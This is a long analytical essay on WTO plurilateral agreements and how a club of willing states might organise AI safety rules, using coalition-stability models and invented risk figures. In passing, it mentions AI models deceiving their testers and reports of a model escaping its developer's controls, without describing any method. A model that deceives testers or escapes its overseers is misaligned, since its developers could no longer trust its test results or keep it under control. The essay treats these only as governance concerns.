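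The ITA's own effect on trade is hard to isolate because countries that expect to sell more electronics are more likely to join. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn (2018), as described by Hoekman and colleagues, studied countries that had joined mainly as part of a wider trade deal. They compared products the ITA covered with similar products it did not, and found that joining had strongly increased these countries' exports and production. This is the best evidence that the ITA increased trade, though it covers only some of the members.

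### The Government Procurement Agreement

The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) is the main closed agreement. Its parties let one another's companies bid on equal terms for a range of government contracts, and they publish their tenders and follow common procedures. Companies from other countries have no right to bid under it.

The Government Procurement Agreement began as one of the "codes" of the Tokyo Round, separate agreements that only some GATT members signed, and took effect in 1981. The Uruguay Round made most of the codes compulsory for all members, but the procurement code stayed optional because many governments wanted to keep using public contracts to support their own industries. GATT's rule against favouring domestic products had never applied to government purchases. The current agreement took effect in 1996, and a revised version took effect in 2014.

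The agreement has opened contracts worth trillions of dollars a year to foreign bidders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2022). But governments buy most things from domestic suppliers even when foreigners can compete. *Think Globally, Buy Locally* (Rickard and Kono, 2014) found little sign that procurement agreements, including this one, had led governments to buy more from abroad. If this is right, the GPA has lasted for decades without much effect on trade.

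The GPA is also under strain. Jean Heilman Grier, a former American procurement negotiator who writes for the consultancy Djaghe, reported that in 2025 other parties complained about American rules requiring domestic materials in public infrastructure, while the United States complained that Ontario had banned purchases from American companies. An American government report that year recommended renegotiating the agreement and leaving it if that failed. One grievance was that some parties open their tenders to countries that have promised nothing in return, so American companies must compete for access that was supposed to be theirs.

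The United States has since tried to close that gap through separate deals. In February 2026 Taiwan promised to keep suppliers from most countries without procurement commitments out of the central government contracts it opens under the GPA or a free trade agreement, with exceptions for the poorest countries (Djaghe).

### Two talks that stopped in 2016

The proposed **Environmental Goods Agreement** would have abolished tariffs on products such as wind turbines, solar panels and water filters. Asia-Pacific governments had already promised to reduce tariffs on a list of 54 such goods, and in July 2014, 14 WTO members began negotiating a longer list. According to American officials, these members accounted for 86% of world trade in environmental goods, a larger share than the 29 governments in Singapore had in technology products. They intended to extend the tariff cuts to all WTO members.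 Four more members joined, but apart from China and Costa Rica, the participants were essentially all rich economies.

The talks collapsed at a ministerial meeting in Geneva in December 2016. Each government wanted to add the products it exported and remove the ones it protected. China reportedly wanted bicycles on the list, and the EU did not. If each of the 18 participants had removed a different 5% of the list, only a tenth would have been left.

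In the earlier example, the 90% group gains 10 overall, but one member might have 5% of the trade and an industry whose losses would cost it 12. That member would lose a net 7 by taking part, so the rest would have to compensate it or leave its product off the list.

The proposed **Trade in Services Agreement** grew out of frustration with the Doha Round, which was holding up talks on banking, transport, telecommunications and other services. Twenty-three WTO members, including the United States, the EU and Japan, began negotiating separately in 2013. China asked to join that year, but the United States was unwilling to let it in.

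Hoekman and colleagues note that the participants, who accounted for about 70% of world trade in services, never settled whether to share the benefits with outsiders. They had good reason to hesitate, since at that share of trade they might have needed a closed agreement to make the deal worthwhile, and an open one would have given China the benefits without any commitments. Hoekman and colleagues attribute the end of the talks in late 2016 to the Trump administration's opposition. The EU had also failed to agree internally on what to offer on cross-border data flows.

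### What separated the successes from the failures

The 1997 deals on telecommunications and financial services were open agreements too, and they help with the comparison.

| Agreement | Who gets the benefits | Participants at the start | Their share of the market | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology, 1996 | All WTO members | 29, then 40 | 83%, then 92.5% | In force |
| Telecommunications, 1997 | All WTO members | 69 | 91% | In force |
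| Financial services, 1997 | All WTO members | 70 | 95% | In force |
| Information technology expansion, 2015 | All WTO members | More than 50 | About 90% | In force |
| Government procurement, 1996 version | Parties only | 7, counting the EU as one | Not a condition | In force |
| Environmental goods | All WTO members | 14, then 18 | 86% | Talks stopped in 2016 |
| Services | Never settled | 23 | About 70% | Talks stopped in 2016 |

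All the successful open agreements reached about 90%. But critical mass alone does not explain their success, because the environmental talks started closer to that level than the technology talks did.

The successful agreements probably asked less of their members. In 1997 the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada charged low tariffs on most technology products, though a few were as high as 17%. A tariff on chips also hurts a country's own computer makers. Many governments were already privatising their telephone companies or opening them to competition. The United States and the EU were charging extra duties on Chinese solar panels while they negotiated the environmental agreement, even though cheap panels should have been as attractive as cheap chips.

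Well-organised support from business seems to have mattered too. Computer companies had factories and suppliers in many of the participating countries and wanted parts to cross borders without tariffs. Makers of bicycles, water filters and wind turbines have no such common interest, because "environmental goods" is a category that negotiators invented. Hoekman and colleagues think successful plurilateral agreements need a group of specialists and companies that understand the problem and have a stake in solving it.

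Timing makes it hard to be confident about any of this. Both failures came at the end of 2016, just after Donald Trump won the American presidency, and the technology expansion succeeded only after the American and Chinese presidents intervened. The environmental talks might have resumed if the election had gone differently, but they were already failing over the product list, and the participants have not gone back to it since.

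### Do outsiders join later?

Supporters of plurilateral agreements often say that a small group can start and others will follow. Collins describes widening membership over time as part of these agreements' purpose. The table suggests that the ITA grew this way.

| Date | ITA participants | Share of world trade in the products |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 29 | 83% |
| March 1997 | 40 | 92.5% |
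| 2008 | 70 | 97% |
| 2012 | 74 | 97% |
| 2020 | 82 | 97% |
| November 2026 | 84 | No recent figure |

The 2008 figure comes from the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page, the 2012 figure from the WTO's (2012) review of the agreement's first 15 years, and the 2020 figure from a later version of the page. Hoekman and colleagues put coverage at 80%, perhaps because they also count the products added in 2015, which fewer governments have accepted.

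The number of participants has more than doubled since March 1997, while their share of trade has risen by less than five percentage points. Most of the newcomers were too small to matter to the original bargain. They already had duty-free access to the members' markets, so joining gave them no new access.

Many of the 55 governments that have joined since Singapore did so because of some other negotiation. Thirteen are now EU members, so the EU's common tariff would have brought them in anyway. China, Saudi Arabia, Viet Nam and Russia accepted the agreement as part of their terms for joining the WTO. Peru and Colombia promised in their trade deals with the United States that they would join.

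China's entry in 2003 was particularly important. It had only about 2% of the trade in 1995 but later accounted for around a third of world exports of computers and telephone equipment. If it had stayed out, it could have exported duty-free to members while charging tariffs on their products, and the original critical mass would no longer have been enough.

Other governments have joined for their own reasons. Panama, a member of the original agreement, asked in October 2026 to join the 2015 expansion, and its ambassador said that more open trade in technology would send a positive signal to investors. Viet Nam had applied earlier that year. But the expansion has grown only from a little over 50 participants to 56 in eleven years, so cheaper imports and better relations with investors have not been enough to bring in many governments.

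The GPA had just 22 parties at the end of 2025, up from seven in 1996. A closed agreement should attract outsiders more strongly than that, because they gain nothing until they join. The 22 parties represent 49 WTO members, counting the EU's members separately. Several of the newcomers, including Armenia, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine, had promised on joining the WTO that they would seek GPA membership. Britain became a separate party only because it left the EU.

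Countries that join the GPA must open their government contracts to foreign bidders, and many developing countries have few companies that could win contracts abroad. Brazil applied in 2020 but withdrew its application in 2023 because its new government wanted to use public purchasing to support domestic industry. China applied in 2007 and is still negotiating. It announced in September 2025 that it would no longer seek special treatment as a developing country in WTO talks, which may remove one obstacle to its joining.

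Existing members can also keep an applicant waiting, because applicants must negotiate terms with them. Djaghe reported that in 2025 one party's concerns held up Costa Rica and two parties' concerns held up Albania. Although governments formed the smaller group to escape the WTO's veto, its members can veto new applicants.

### Who writes the rules

The usual objection to plurilateral agreements is that a few countries write the rules and others later have to accept them. Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse (2025), in *Plurilateralism*, are broadly sympathetic to these agreements but count the sidelining of developing countries among the main risks. SUNS (1997) reported that the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada did most of the negotiating on the ITA. Governments that joined later accepted the product list those four had largely settled.

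The Tokyo Round codes are stronger evidence for the objection. In 1979 a minority of GATT members, mostly rich countries, signed codes on subjects such as subsidies, product standards and customs valuation. Fifteen years later the Uruguay Round made revised versions compulsory for every WTO member, including governments that had stayed out of the original codes. Outsiders therefore have reason to worry that a new voluntary agreement may later become compulsory.

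These worries do not always stop governments from joining. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group said nothing positive about plurilateral agreements in the reform talks, although two thirds of its members belong to the one on investment. Those governments may like that agreement and still fear the precedent.

The main reply is that the terms of entry can protect latecomers. In 2006 the economist Robert Lawrence proposed treating the WTO as a "club of clubs", in which all members would share a core of common rules and could choose to join further agreements that met common conditions. Bernard Hoekman and Charles Sabel have developed a similar idea for agreements on regulation. The code of conduct that Hoekman and colleagues set out, drawing on this work, includes these conditions:

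- Any WTO member may join later, under published requirements and procedures.
- Newcomers face terms no stricter than those the existing members accepted, adjusted for later changes in the rules.
- Members must give reasons if they reject an applicant.
- Members help countries that want to join but lack the staff or institutions to meet the requirements, and let them take on duties in stages.
- Outsiders get full information and can observe the committee that runs the agreement.

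A group of mostly rich countries began negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2008. It was meant to let other countries join, but its text left a committee of members to set the terms for each applicant. The agreement never took effect. The European Parliament rejected it after a campaign in which critics objected to the secrecy of the talks and the small number of developing countries involved.

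The code would limit what existing members can demand from newcomers, and it would at least have gotten Costa Rica and Albania a written explanation. It would not give latecomers a say over rules that others had already written. To have a say, they need to take part in the negotiations from the start, or the rules need to come in parts that they can accept separately.

The 1997 telecommunications deal let governments adopt its paper on good regulation, which provides for an independent regulator and connection fees that reflect costs, without promising to open their markets. So far 82 WTO members have adopted it. The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), by contrast, combines fair tendering procedures with market access commitments, and Hoekman and colleagues think this has kept out countries that could have benefited from the procedures alone. At Cancún in 2003, many developing countries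 refused even to negotiate a separate agreement on open tendering because they suspected that demands for market access would follow.

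## When a plurilateral agreement seeks a place in the WTO

The participants in the 1996 technology agreement hardly needed anyone else's permission, because they were only cutting their own tariffs. Common rules on regulation are harder to fit into the WTO. At the 2017 Buenos Aires conference, groups of members launched talks on such rules for investment, electronic commerce and services. All three groups finished their texts, but only the services group has brought its agreement into force inside the WTO.

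### What a group gains by joining

Any group of governments can sign a treaty outside the WTO, but they want to bring it in because the WTO already has institutions a new treaty would lack. Its Secretariat organises meetings and trains officials from poorer countries. Under its dispute procedure, a government that wins a case can raise tariffs on the loser's goods until the loser complies, and few other treaties have such a strong threat. Junio (2026) notes in *MC14 in Yaoundé* that the investment agreement is harder to enforce while it stays outside the WTO. Peter Ungphakorn warned in *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO* that taking the e-commerce text outside would greatly reduce its effect on commerce.

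The WTO also lends an agreement some legitimacy, because every member has at least had the chance to take part. Two trade specialists at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, credit the WTO with giving the e-commerce group a meeting place and a deadline.

A plurilateral agreement enters the WTO through Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement. Under Article X:9, its parties ask for admission, and ministers "may decide exclusively by consensus" to grant it. The word "exclusively" rules out the vote that Article IX allows when consensus fails on other matters. Annex 4 began in 1995 with four agreements, on government procurement, civil aircraft, dairy products and beef. Members dropped the dairy and beef agreements in 1997 and have never added a new one.

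Once an agreement is in Annex 4, outsiders have very little control over it. The parties can amend it under its own rules, and only they can ask for its removal. A government that wants to set conditions therefore has to do so before it lets the agreement in. This gives a state some reason to veto an agreement even if it would owe nothing under it.

### Investment: 165 members against one

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is meant to make it easier for foreign companies to invest, mainly by getting governments to publish their rules and simplify their paperwork. In St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal stress how modest the agreement is. It doesn't open any sector to foreigners, protect investors against expropriation or let them sue governments before international tribunals.

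The participants first asked for admission to Annex 4 at the Abu Dhabi conference in February 2024. By October 2026 they had asked twelve times without success, by Trade β Blog's count. South Africa dropped its resistance in December 2025. Türkiye's trade minister lifted the country's objection at the opening session in Yaoundé in March 2026, which left India as the only opponent of an agreement with 129 participants. Two more have joined since, bringing the total to 131, or 79% of WTO members.

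*After Yaoundé* (2026), a commentary from the German development institute IDOS, gives the count in Yaoundé as 165 against one. Junio reports that 165 members were in favour, which probably overstates support, since 36 of them had not joined the agreement and consensus required only that they not object.

India might be holding out for a concession. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that India could soften its position in return for a permanent solution on its public food stocks. India says it objects on principle. It would refuse in either case, so we can't infer its motive from the twelve failures.

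### E-commerce: starting without permission

The e-commerce group has gone ahead without having its agreement admitted to the WTO. *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal* (Horseman, 2024) reported that the group concluded its text in July 2024, after five years of negotiation and without the United States. The United States had helped to launch the talks. According to the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of these agreements, the Biden administration removed provisions on cross-border data flows and source code, and the United States then left, partly over the text's exceptions for security and personal data.

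Most of the remaining rules are uncontroversial. Parties must not reject an electronic signature or contract just because it is electronic, and their customs offices must accept electronic forms, with some exceptions. Many other provisions only require a government to "endeavour" to do something. The participants also promise one another not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which became more important when the WTO-wide moratorium lapsed in Yaoundé.

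Support has fallen as the commitments have become more definite. About 90 members took part in the talks, and 82 backed the 2024 text. In June 2026, 73 supported it and 67 had signed up to apply it (these figures are from eTrade for all, except the 82). Those 67 members still account for about 70% of world trade.

The General Council failed to agree on admission in February and December 2025. On 28 March 2026, 66 members announced in Yaoundé that they would apply the agreement anyway. Their plan is in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). They added an annex that applies until the agreement enters Annex 4 and then switches off. Meanwhile the agreement borrows from the WTO:

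- The director-general is the depositary, the official who keeps the original text and receives each government's ratification.
- The WTO Secretariat services the agreement.
- The WTO's dispute rules apply, but the parties' own committee takes the place of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body.
- Any WTO member may join, or observe the committee by sending it a written notice.

The e-commerce agreement's interim annex borrows the WTO's dispute rules and improves on them in one way. The WTO's Appellate Body no longer has any judges, so a government that loses a WTO case can stall the ruling by appealing. Under the annex, appeals go to three arbitrators, who have 90 days to issue a final award. But the annex treats the e-commerce agreement as the only agreement covered by these rules, so the winner appears unable to retaliate with tariffs on the loser's goods, as it might in the WTO. It would be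 limited to withdrawing benefits under the e-commerce agreement, where many of the duties are soft.

The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 others would be enough. The other 40 participants could not reach 45 without the EU. The European Commission asked EU governments to approve ratification in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026). Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*). The coordinators, Australia, Japan and Singapore, are aiming for mid-2027, which Singapore's ambassador called ambitious but feasible.

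### The quarrel over the director-general

On 10 June 2026 the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, sent members a certified copy of the agreement, a routine task for a depositary. Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO* that unnamed trade envoys called it a gross violation of WTO rules.

India and Pakistan put the matter on the General Council's agenda for 14 and 15 July. Pakistan reportedly had no problem with the agreement's substance, but it objected that the participants were using the WTO's staff and its head without consulting the other members. India asked about the legal basis for the arrangements, including the new committee, and warned of precedents with "fundamental ramifications". Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Brazil and the United States, which normally accept plurilateral talks, joined the questioning.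 The United States said the agreement "is not a WTO agreement". China and Singapore defended the arrangements.

Washington and New Delhi were probably worried about different things. In March the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had spoken favourably of "interim plurilaterals" that groups could adopt without full consensus, and in May Washington launched its own pact on digital customs duties. Its ambassador, Joseph Barloon, said that it would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members", The Nation Thailand reported. The United States does not object to small groups, but it wants a Secretariat that stays out of policy, which is hard to reconcile with a director-general who takes on tasks that members have not approved.

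*The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity* (Mohamadieh, 2026) makes the fullest legal case against Okonjo-Iweala. Article XIV:4 of the WTO Agreement makes the director-general depositary of plurilateral agreements, and Article II:3 defines these as the ones in Annex 4. Mohamadieh concludes that the director-general has no mandate to act as depositary for any others. Acting as depositary also takes up WTO lawyers' time, and the participants could have named one of their own governments instead.

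The Secretariat argues that nothing in the WTO Agreement forbids the director-general from holding an agreement outside Annex 4, and that international treaty law and UN practice support doing so. Article XIV:4 requires the director-general to hold Annex 4 agreements but does not rule out holding others, so the Secretariat seems to have the stronger argument on this narrow point. Servicing the agreement is harder to defend, because all members contribute to the Secretariat's budget, including those that refused to admit the agreement to the WTO.

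The participants circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September, but the quarrel continued. At the General Council meeting of 5 and 6 October, the United States again argued that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

### Services: writing the rules into your own schedule

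The agreement on services regulation covers the licences, qualifications and technical standards that governments require of service providers such as engineers or banks. It calls for governments to make these procedures clear and handle applications fairly. Each participant wrote the same rules into its own schedule of WTO commitments instead of seeking a place for the agreement in Annex 4. The agreement entered into force in 2024 with 55 members, by IDOS's count.

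The 1997 telecommunications deal had used the same method. India and South Africa objected at first, but as with tariff cuts, it is hard to argue that such promises harm anyone's rights. The commitments become part of WTO law, and members can enforce them through the ordinary dispute procedure.

The method works only for subjects that schedules cover, which are tariffs and access for services. An investment agreement also deals with mines, farms and factories, and the e-commerce agreement deals with customs forms, so IDOS thinks neither can use this method. Participants must also give the benefits to every member. This is a small burden for rules of this kind, because a government that publishes its licensing rules online makes them available to everybody. RSIS makes the same point about regulation generally. Free riding therefore matters much less here than it did in the tariff talks.

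### India's case

India would have no obligations under the investment agreement, and it objects largely to how the agreement came about. Members removed investment from the Doha agenda in 2004. If a group can negotiate on the subject anyway and then ask to have its agreement added to the WTO, the limits that all members agreed on have little effect. India's commerce ministry said in March that the agreement risked eroding the WTO's "functional limits".

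Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand trade law academic whom Kanth quotes, extends this argument to the e-commerce group. If groups can use the WTO's name and staff without consensus, they have no reason to seek it, and Article X:9 becomes a formality. If the director-general may serve such agreements, the office has no clear limits. The group can also keep negotiating among its members and pre-empt talks that the full membership has begun. Kelsey expects the largest economies to gain most, because they have the influence to decide which subjects such groups take up.

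Poorer states may also lose bargaining power. Suppose that rich countries value a set of digital rules at 10 and would lose 4 by cutting the farm subsidies India complains about. If they need India's consent to the rules, they can cut the subsidies and still gain 6. If they can write the rules among themselves and keep 7 of the 10, they will do that and leave their subsidies alone. India then gets no subsidy cuts, even though no one has broken a promise to it.

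India has proposed agreeing on safeguards first. On 16 September 2026 it circulated "guiding principles" for developing them, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). Days earlier, a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi had endorsed finding "appropriate pathways" for plurilateral agreements into the WTO. Experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to look conciliatory. It had repeated its hard line as recently as December 2025. Members still have to negotiate the safeguards themselves.

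Other developing countries share some of these worries. In October the 64 African, Caribbean and Pacific members proposed that plurilateral agreements stay within the WTO's mandate and that nobody present them as a substitute for consensus.

### The participants' answers

The EU (2026) told the General Council in July that the e-commerce agreement was "too important to be left on a shelf". Any member could attend the group's plenary meetings, any member may join the agreement, and those that stay out take on no duties. The EU also insisted that the investment agreement should not have to wait for wider reform. This is a fair objection to India's proposed sequence, because the safeguards would themselves need consensus and the target date for results from the reform talks is 2028.

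On the investment agreement, India's claim to speak for poorer countries is weak. Ninety-four of the participants are developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed. Sauvant and Aggarwal point out that India has already carried out similar reforms at home, and Mehta (2026) makes the same criticism in *India's WTO Paradox*. IDOS adds that India negotiates many of the same rules in its bilateral deals, and concludes that India is mainly protecting its veto.

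That is consistent with the argument about bargaining power, since a country can like a rule and still want something in return for accepting it. But nobody has been making concessions, and India still has only temporary protection for its food stocks. A veto helps a country bargain only if the other side would rather make concessions than go without an agreement, and the e-commerce group has shown that it would rather bypass the veto.

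When India and its allies refused to let the agreement into Annex 4, they also helped create the precedent they feared. The group now has its own committee and appeals, and members have agreed no safeguards for any of it. Okonjo-Iweala suggested in Yaoundé that the investment group might do something similar, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the idea. In *India Must Wargame the Emergent WTO* (2026), Sangeeta Godbole, a former Indian trade negotiator, considers the resistance principled but warns that others will write the rules without India.

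### Inside, beside or outside: the choice for AI

A group of states that agreed on AI safety rules would face the same choice about where to put them.

| Place | Trade example | What the group gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a universal body, with its consent | Investment facilitation, still waiting | Staff, enforcement and recognition | One outsider can keep it waiting for years |
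| Inside, through each member's own commitments | Services regulation | Binding rules with little danger of a veto | Only some subjects fit, and outsiders share the benefits |
| Beside it, borrowing its services | E-commerce | An early start, with the door open to later admission | Outsiders contest the borrowing, and enforcement is weaker |
| Outside it | The American pact on digital duties | Full control over members and rules | It has to build its own institutions, and outsiders may see it as illegitimate |

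States negotiating an AI safety agreement have less to gain from placing it inside a universal body than trade negotiators do. The WTO can offer a working dispute system, but no universal body has one for AI, or a set of binding commitments to which a government could add a promise to test its models. Governments could pass matching national laws, but no state could then take another to court for ignoring its own. For now, a universal body can offer mainly legitimacy, and giving every member a veto would be a lot to concede for that.

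Whether a single member has a veto depends on the body. After states negotiated the Ottawa landmine treaty on their own, the UN Secretary-General became its depositary, as Okonjo-Iweala did for the e-commerce agreement. This caused no comparable quarrel, because the UN General Assembly decides by majority and passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to provide the services the treaty required. An AI group would do better to seek recognition from a body that can vote than from one that works by consensus.

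The founders of a universal body can also decide in advance whether it may serve smaller agreements. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency allows it to apply safeguards, its inspections of nuclear material, whenever the parties to another agreement ask. This allowed the agency to inspect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though its members India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty. If governments create a world AI organisation, a similar clause would let its staff serve a smaller agreement without a dispute over each task. The clause should also require the parties to that agreement to pay for the work, which would remove the strongest objection to the e-commerce arrangement.

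A universal body's staff are better suited to some tasks than others. The e-commerce committee can admit any WTO member as an observer because its business is mostly harmless. Reports of how a model escaped its developer's controls, or test results on biological weapons, would be dangerous to share with 190 governments. A group could reasonably leave ratifications and training to a universal body and keep inspections and incident reports within the group.

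Delay is also likely to do more harm in AI safety than in trade. A country that wants simpler investment procedures can adopt them on its own, as India did, while the agreement waits to be added to Annex 4. A state that wants others to test their models gets nothing until they agree, and a compute threshold may be out of date after three years of waiting. The e-commerce group's annex is worth copying for this reason. A group of states with an AI agreement could start with its own committee and hand over some of the work if a universal body later accepted the agreement. By then, though, the members might have grown used to running the agreement themselves, and only they could ask the universal body to accept it.

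## Would a club of willing states make AI safer?

The e-commerce group could go ahead without India because its members gain from common rules whether or not India follows them. Tariff cuts are similar once a group reaches critical mass, because a country that keeps its tariffs high does not undo anyone else's cut. AI safety rules may not work this way, because a government could make its companies test every model and still face a disaster if a company in another country released a dangerous one.

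### Whose effort counts

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection depends on whoever builds least, and a family that builds higher than its neighbours wastes its money. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, by contrast, a single hit is enough, so only the best shot counts. Economists writing about shared goods had mostly assumed that everybody's contributions add up.

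Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, sorted international problems the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table adds an AI counterpart to each of Barrett's examples.

| Protection depends on | Barrett's example | AI counterpart | What a group of willing states can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Reducing the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks | A part, in proportion to its members' share of the problem |
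| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers | Everything, even if the group has one member |
| Weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model off the internet | Little until the last state joins |

If one laboratory invented a reliable test for deception and published it, every country could use it. But every developer would still have to use the test, and the laboratory couldn't do that for them. Smallpox is an example of how states can handle a problem when success depends on the weakest effort. Rich countries had to keep vaccinating at home until the disease had disappeared everywhere, so they had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

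Preventing the accidental release of a model that its developer cannot control depends partly on developers' total effort and partly on the weakest link among them. One failure can harm everybody, but a failure is less likely when there are fewer careless developers.

### Five states and one outsider

Suppose five states build advanced AI, and each has a 5% chance each year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe in all five. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the yearly risk is 22.6%. Now suppose some of them adopt safety rules that cut their own risk to 1%.

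| Who adopts the rules | Outsider's own risk | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 22.6% |
| Four states | 5% | 8.7% |
| Four states, with rules so good that their own risk is zero | 5% | 5.0% |
| All five states | – | 4.9% |
| Four states, and some work moves to the outsider | 10% | 13.5% |
| Four states, and a lot of work moves to the outsider | 25% | 28.0% |

A club of four of the five states removes well over half of the risk, so a safety rule still has value if one state stays out. That state then accounts for most of the remaining risk, and bringing it in under ordinary rules would reduce risk slightly more than eliminating the risk that the other four still pose.

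The club makes things worse if the outsider's own risk passes about 19%, nearly four times its starting level. That risk might rise because developers move their research abroad to avoid the rules, or because customers switch to the outsider's cheaper or less restricted models and so fund its next ones. But a rise that large would take a great many chips, power stations and engineers, and most of these are hard to move in a year or two. If the outsider's companies make progress largely by copying the leaders, rules that slow the leaders will also slow the outsider.

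These figures assume that the states are equally dangerous, that the rules work as promised, and that failures in different states are independent. The 5% is invented, and it is very high, since with no rules it would make a catastrophe about 92% likely within ten years.

The club reduces risk less if failures are linked. Developers in different countries use similar methods, and one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, the five states either all fail in the same year or none does. The yearly risk of a failure is then 5% with or without a club of four, because the state outside it fails as often as before. The risk falls to 1% only when all five adopt the rules.

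The assumption that the states are equally dangerous is plainly wrong for frontier AI. Suppose two of the five, the big developers, carry a 10% risk each and the other three 1% each, for a combined risk of 21.4%, and suppose the rules again cut a state's risk by four fifths. A club of four that leaves out one big developer lowers the combined risk to 12.3%, while a club of only the two big developers lowers it to 6.8%.

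### Why voluntary clubs stay small

The five-state example assumes that four states would adopt the rules. Suppose that following the rules is as bad for each state as ten percentage points of added risk. If all five adopt them, each is about 18 points safer, so they all gain. But if one state drops out, the risk rises only from 4.9% to 8.7%. That state avoids a burden equal to 10 points of risk and accepts less than 4 points of added risk, while the other four face the same added risk and get nothing in return. Every state has the same incentive to drop out, so the agreement unravels.

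*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews how economists have studied this problem. Since nobody can force a sovereign state to join, economists look for agreements that states would keep voluntarily. An agreement has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first applied these tests to price-fixing cartels, whose members are also tempted to leave while the others keep prices high.

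Barrett showed in 1994 that self-enforcing environmental agreements tend to be small. In a simple version of his model, ten states each decide how much effort to make. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every state, and making *q* units costs a state *q*²/2. A state acting alone stops at one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. The members of a coalition of *s* states count the benefit to all of them, so each makes *s* units.

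| Members of the coalition | Total effort by all ten states | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A coalition of three barely holds, and every larger one falls apart, although all ten states would be far better off if they all cooperated. A member of a coalition of *s* states gains (*s* − 1)(*s* − 3)/2 by leaving, which is positive when *s* is four or more. This gain doesn't depend on the total number of states, so with a hundred states the stable coalition would still have three members. Barrett found that large agreements can hold under other assumptions, but mainly where cooperation adds little to what states would have done on their own. This fits the customs agreement, which many governments had reasons to carry out anyway.

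Companies in one country have a similar problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Other American AI leaders soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking companies would slow down without being forced to by a government. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of it. Companies may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can, because each may race if it expects the others to.

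### Penalties for staying out

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club as a remedy. Its member states would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, the only stable coalitions without penalties did very little to cut emissions. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff was not enough at $100 a ton.

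In the ten-state model, a weak rule with wide membership and a small penalty can produce more total effort than a strong rule that only a few states accept. Keeping all ten states at ten units each would take a penalty for leaving of at least 31.5. If the ten agree on only two units each, every member gets a payoff of 18. A member that drops back to one unit while the others carry on gets 18.5, so a penalty of a little more than 0.5 keeps everyone in. Total effort is then 20, compared with 16 from three enthusiasts and seven free riders.

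A penalty like the one Nordhaus proposed would break current WTO rules, because a tariff aimed at countries outside the club violates the MFN rule and would often exceed the tariff ceilings that WTO members have promised. Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change. That would require something close to consensus, which WTO members rarely reach.

### What is different about AI

The small coalitions in Barrett's model are less discouraging for AI than for the climate. Three countries can do little about emissions that come from everywhere, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier AI development. However, the states in Barrett's model are interchangeable, whereas an AI agreement needs the United States and China, which are rivals.

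A rival also has a motive for cheating that a polluter lacks, because it might gain a lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a case with two blocs. If both keep an agreement, they avoid the main risks and the balance of power stays roughly the same. If they race, they run a significant risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm both. But one bloc could sign and then cheat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also warns that states may sign and carry on through classified programmes or private companies.

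Whether a bloc gains by cheating depends on how likely it is to be caught in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bloc values the present balance at 100, winning the race at 150 and a catastrophe at 0, and expects an open race to be worth 70. If it cheats undetected, it has an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so cheating is worth 120. If the other side has a chance *d* of finding out in time to start racing too, cheating is worth 70*d* + 120(1 − *d*). That is less than 100 once *d* passes 40%, so inspectors could deter cheating without catching every case.

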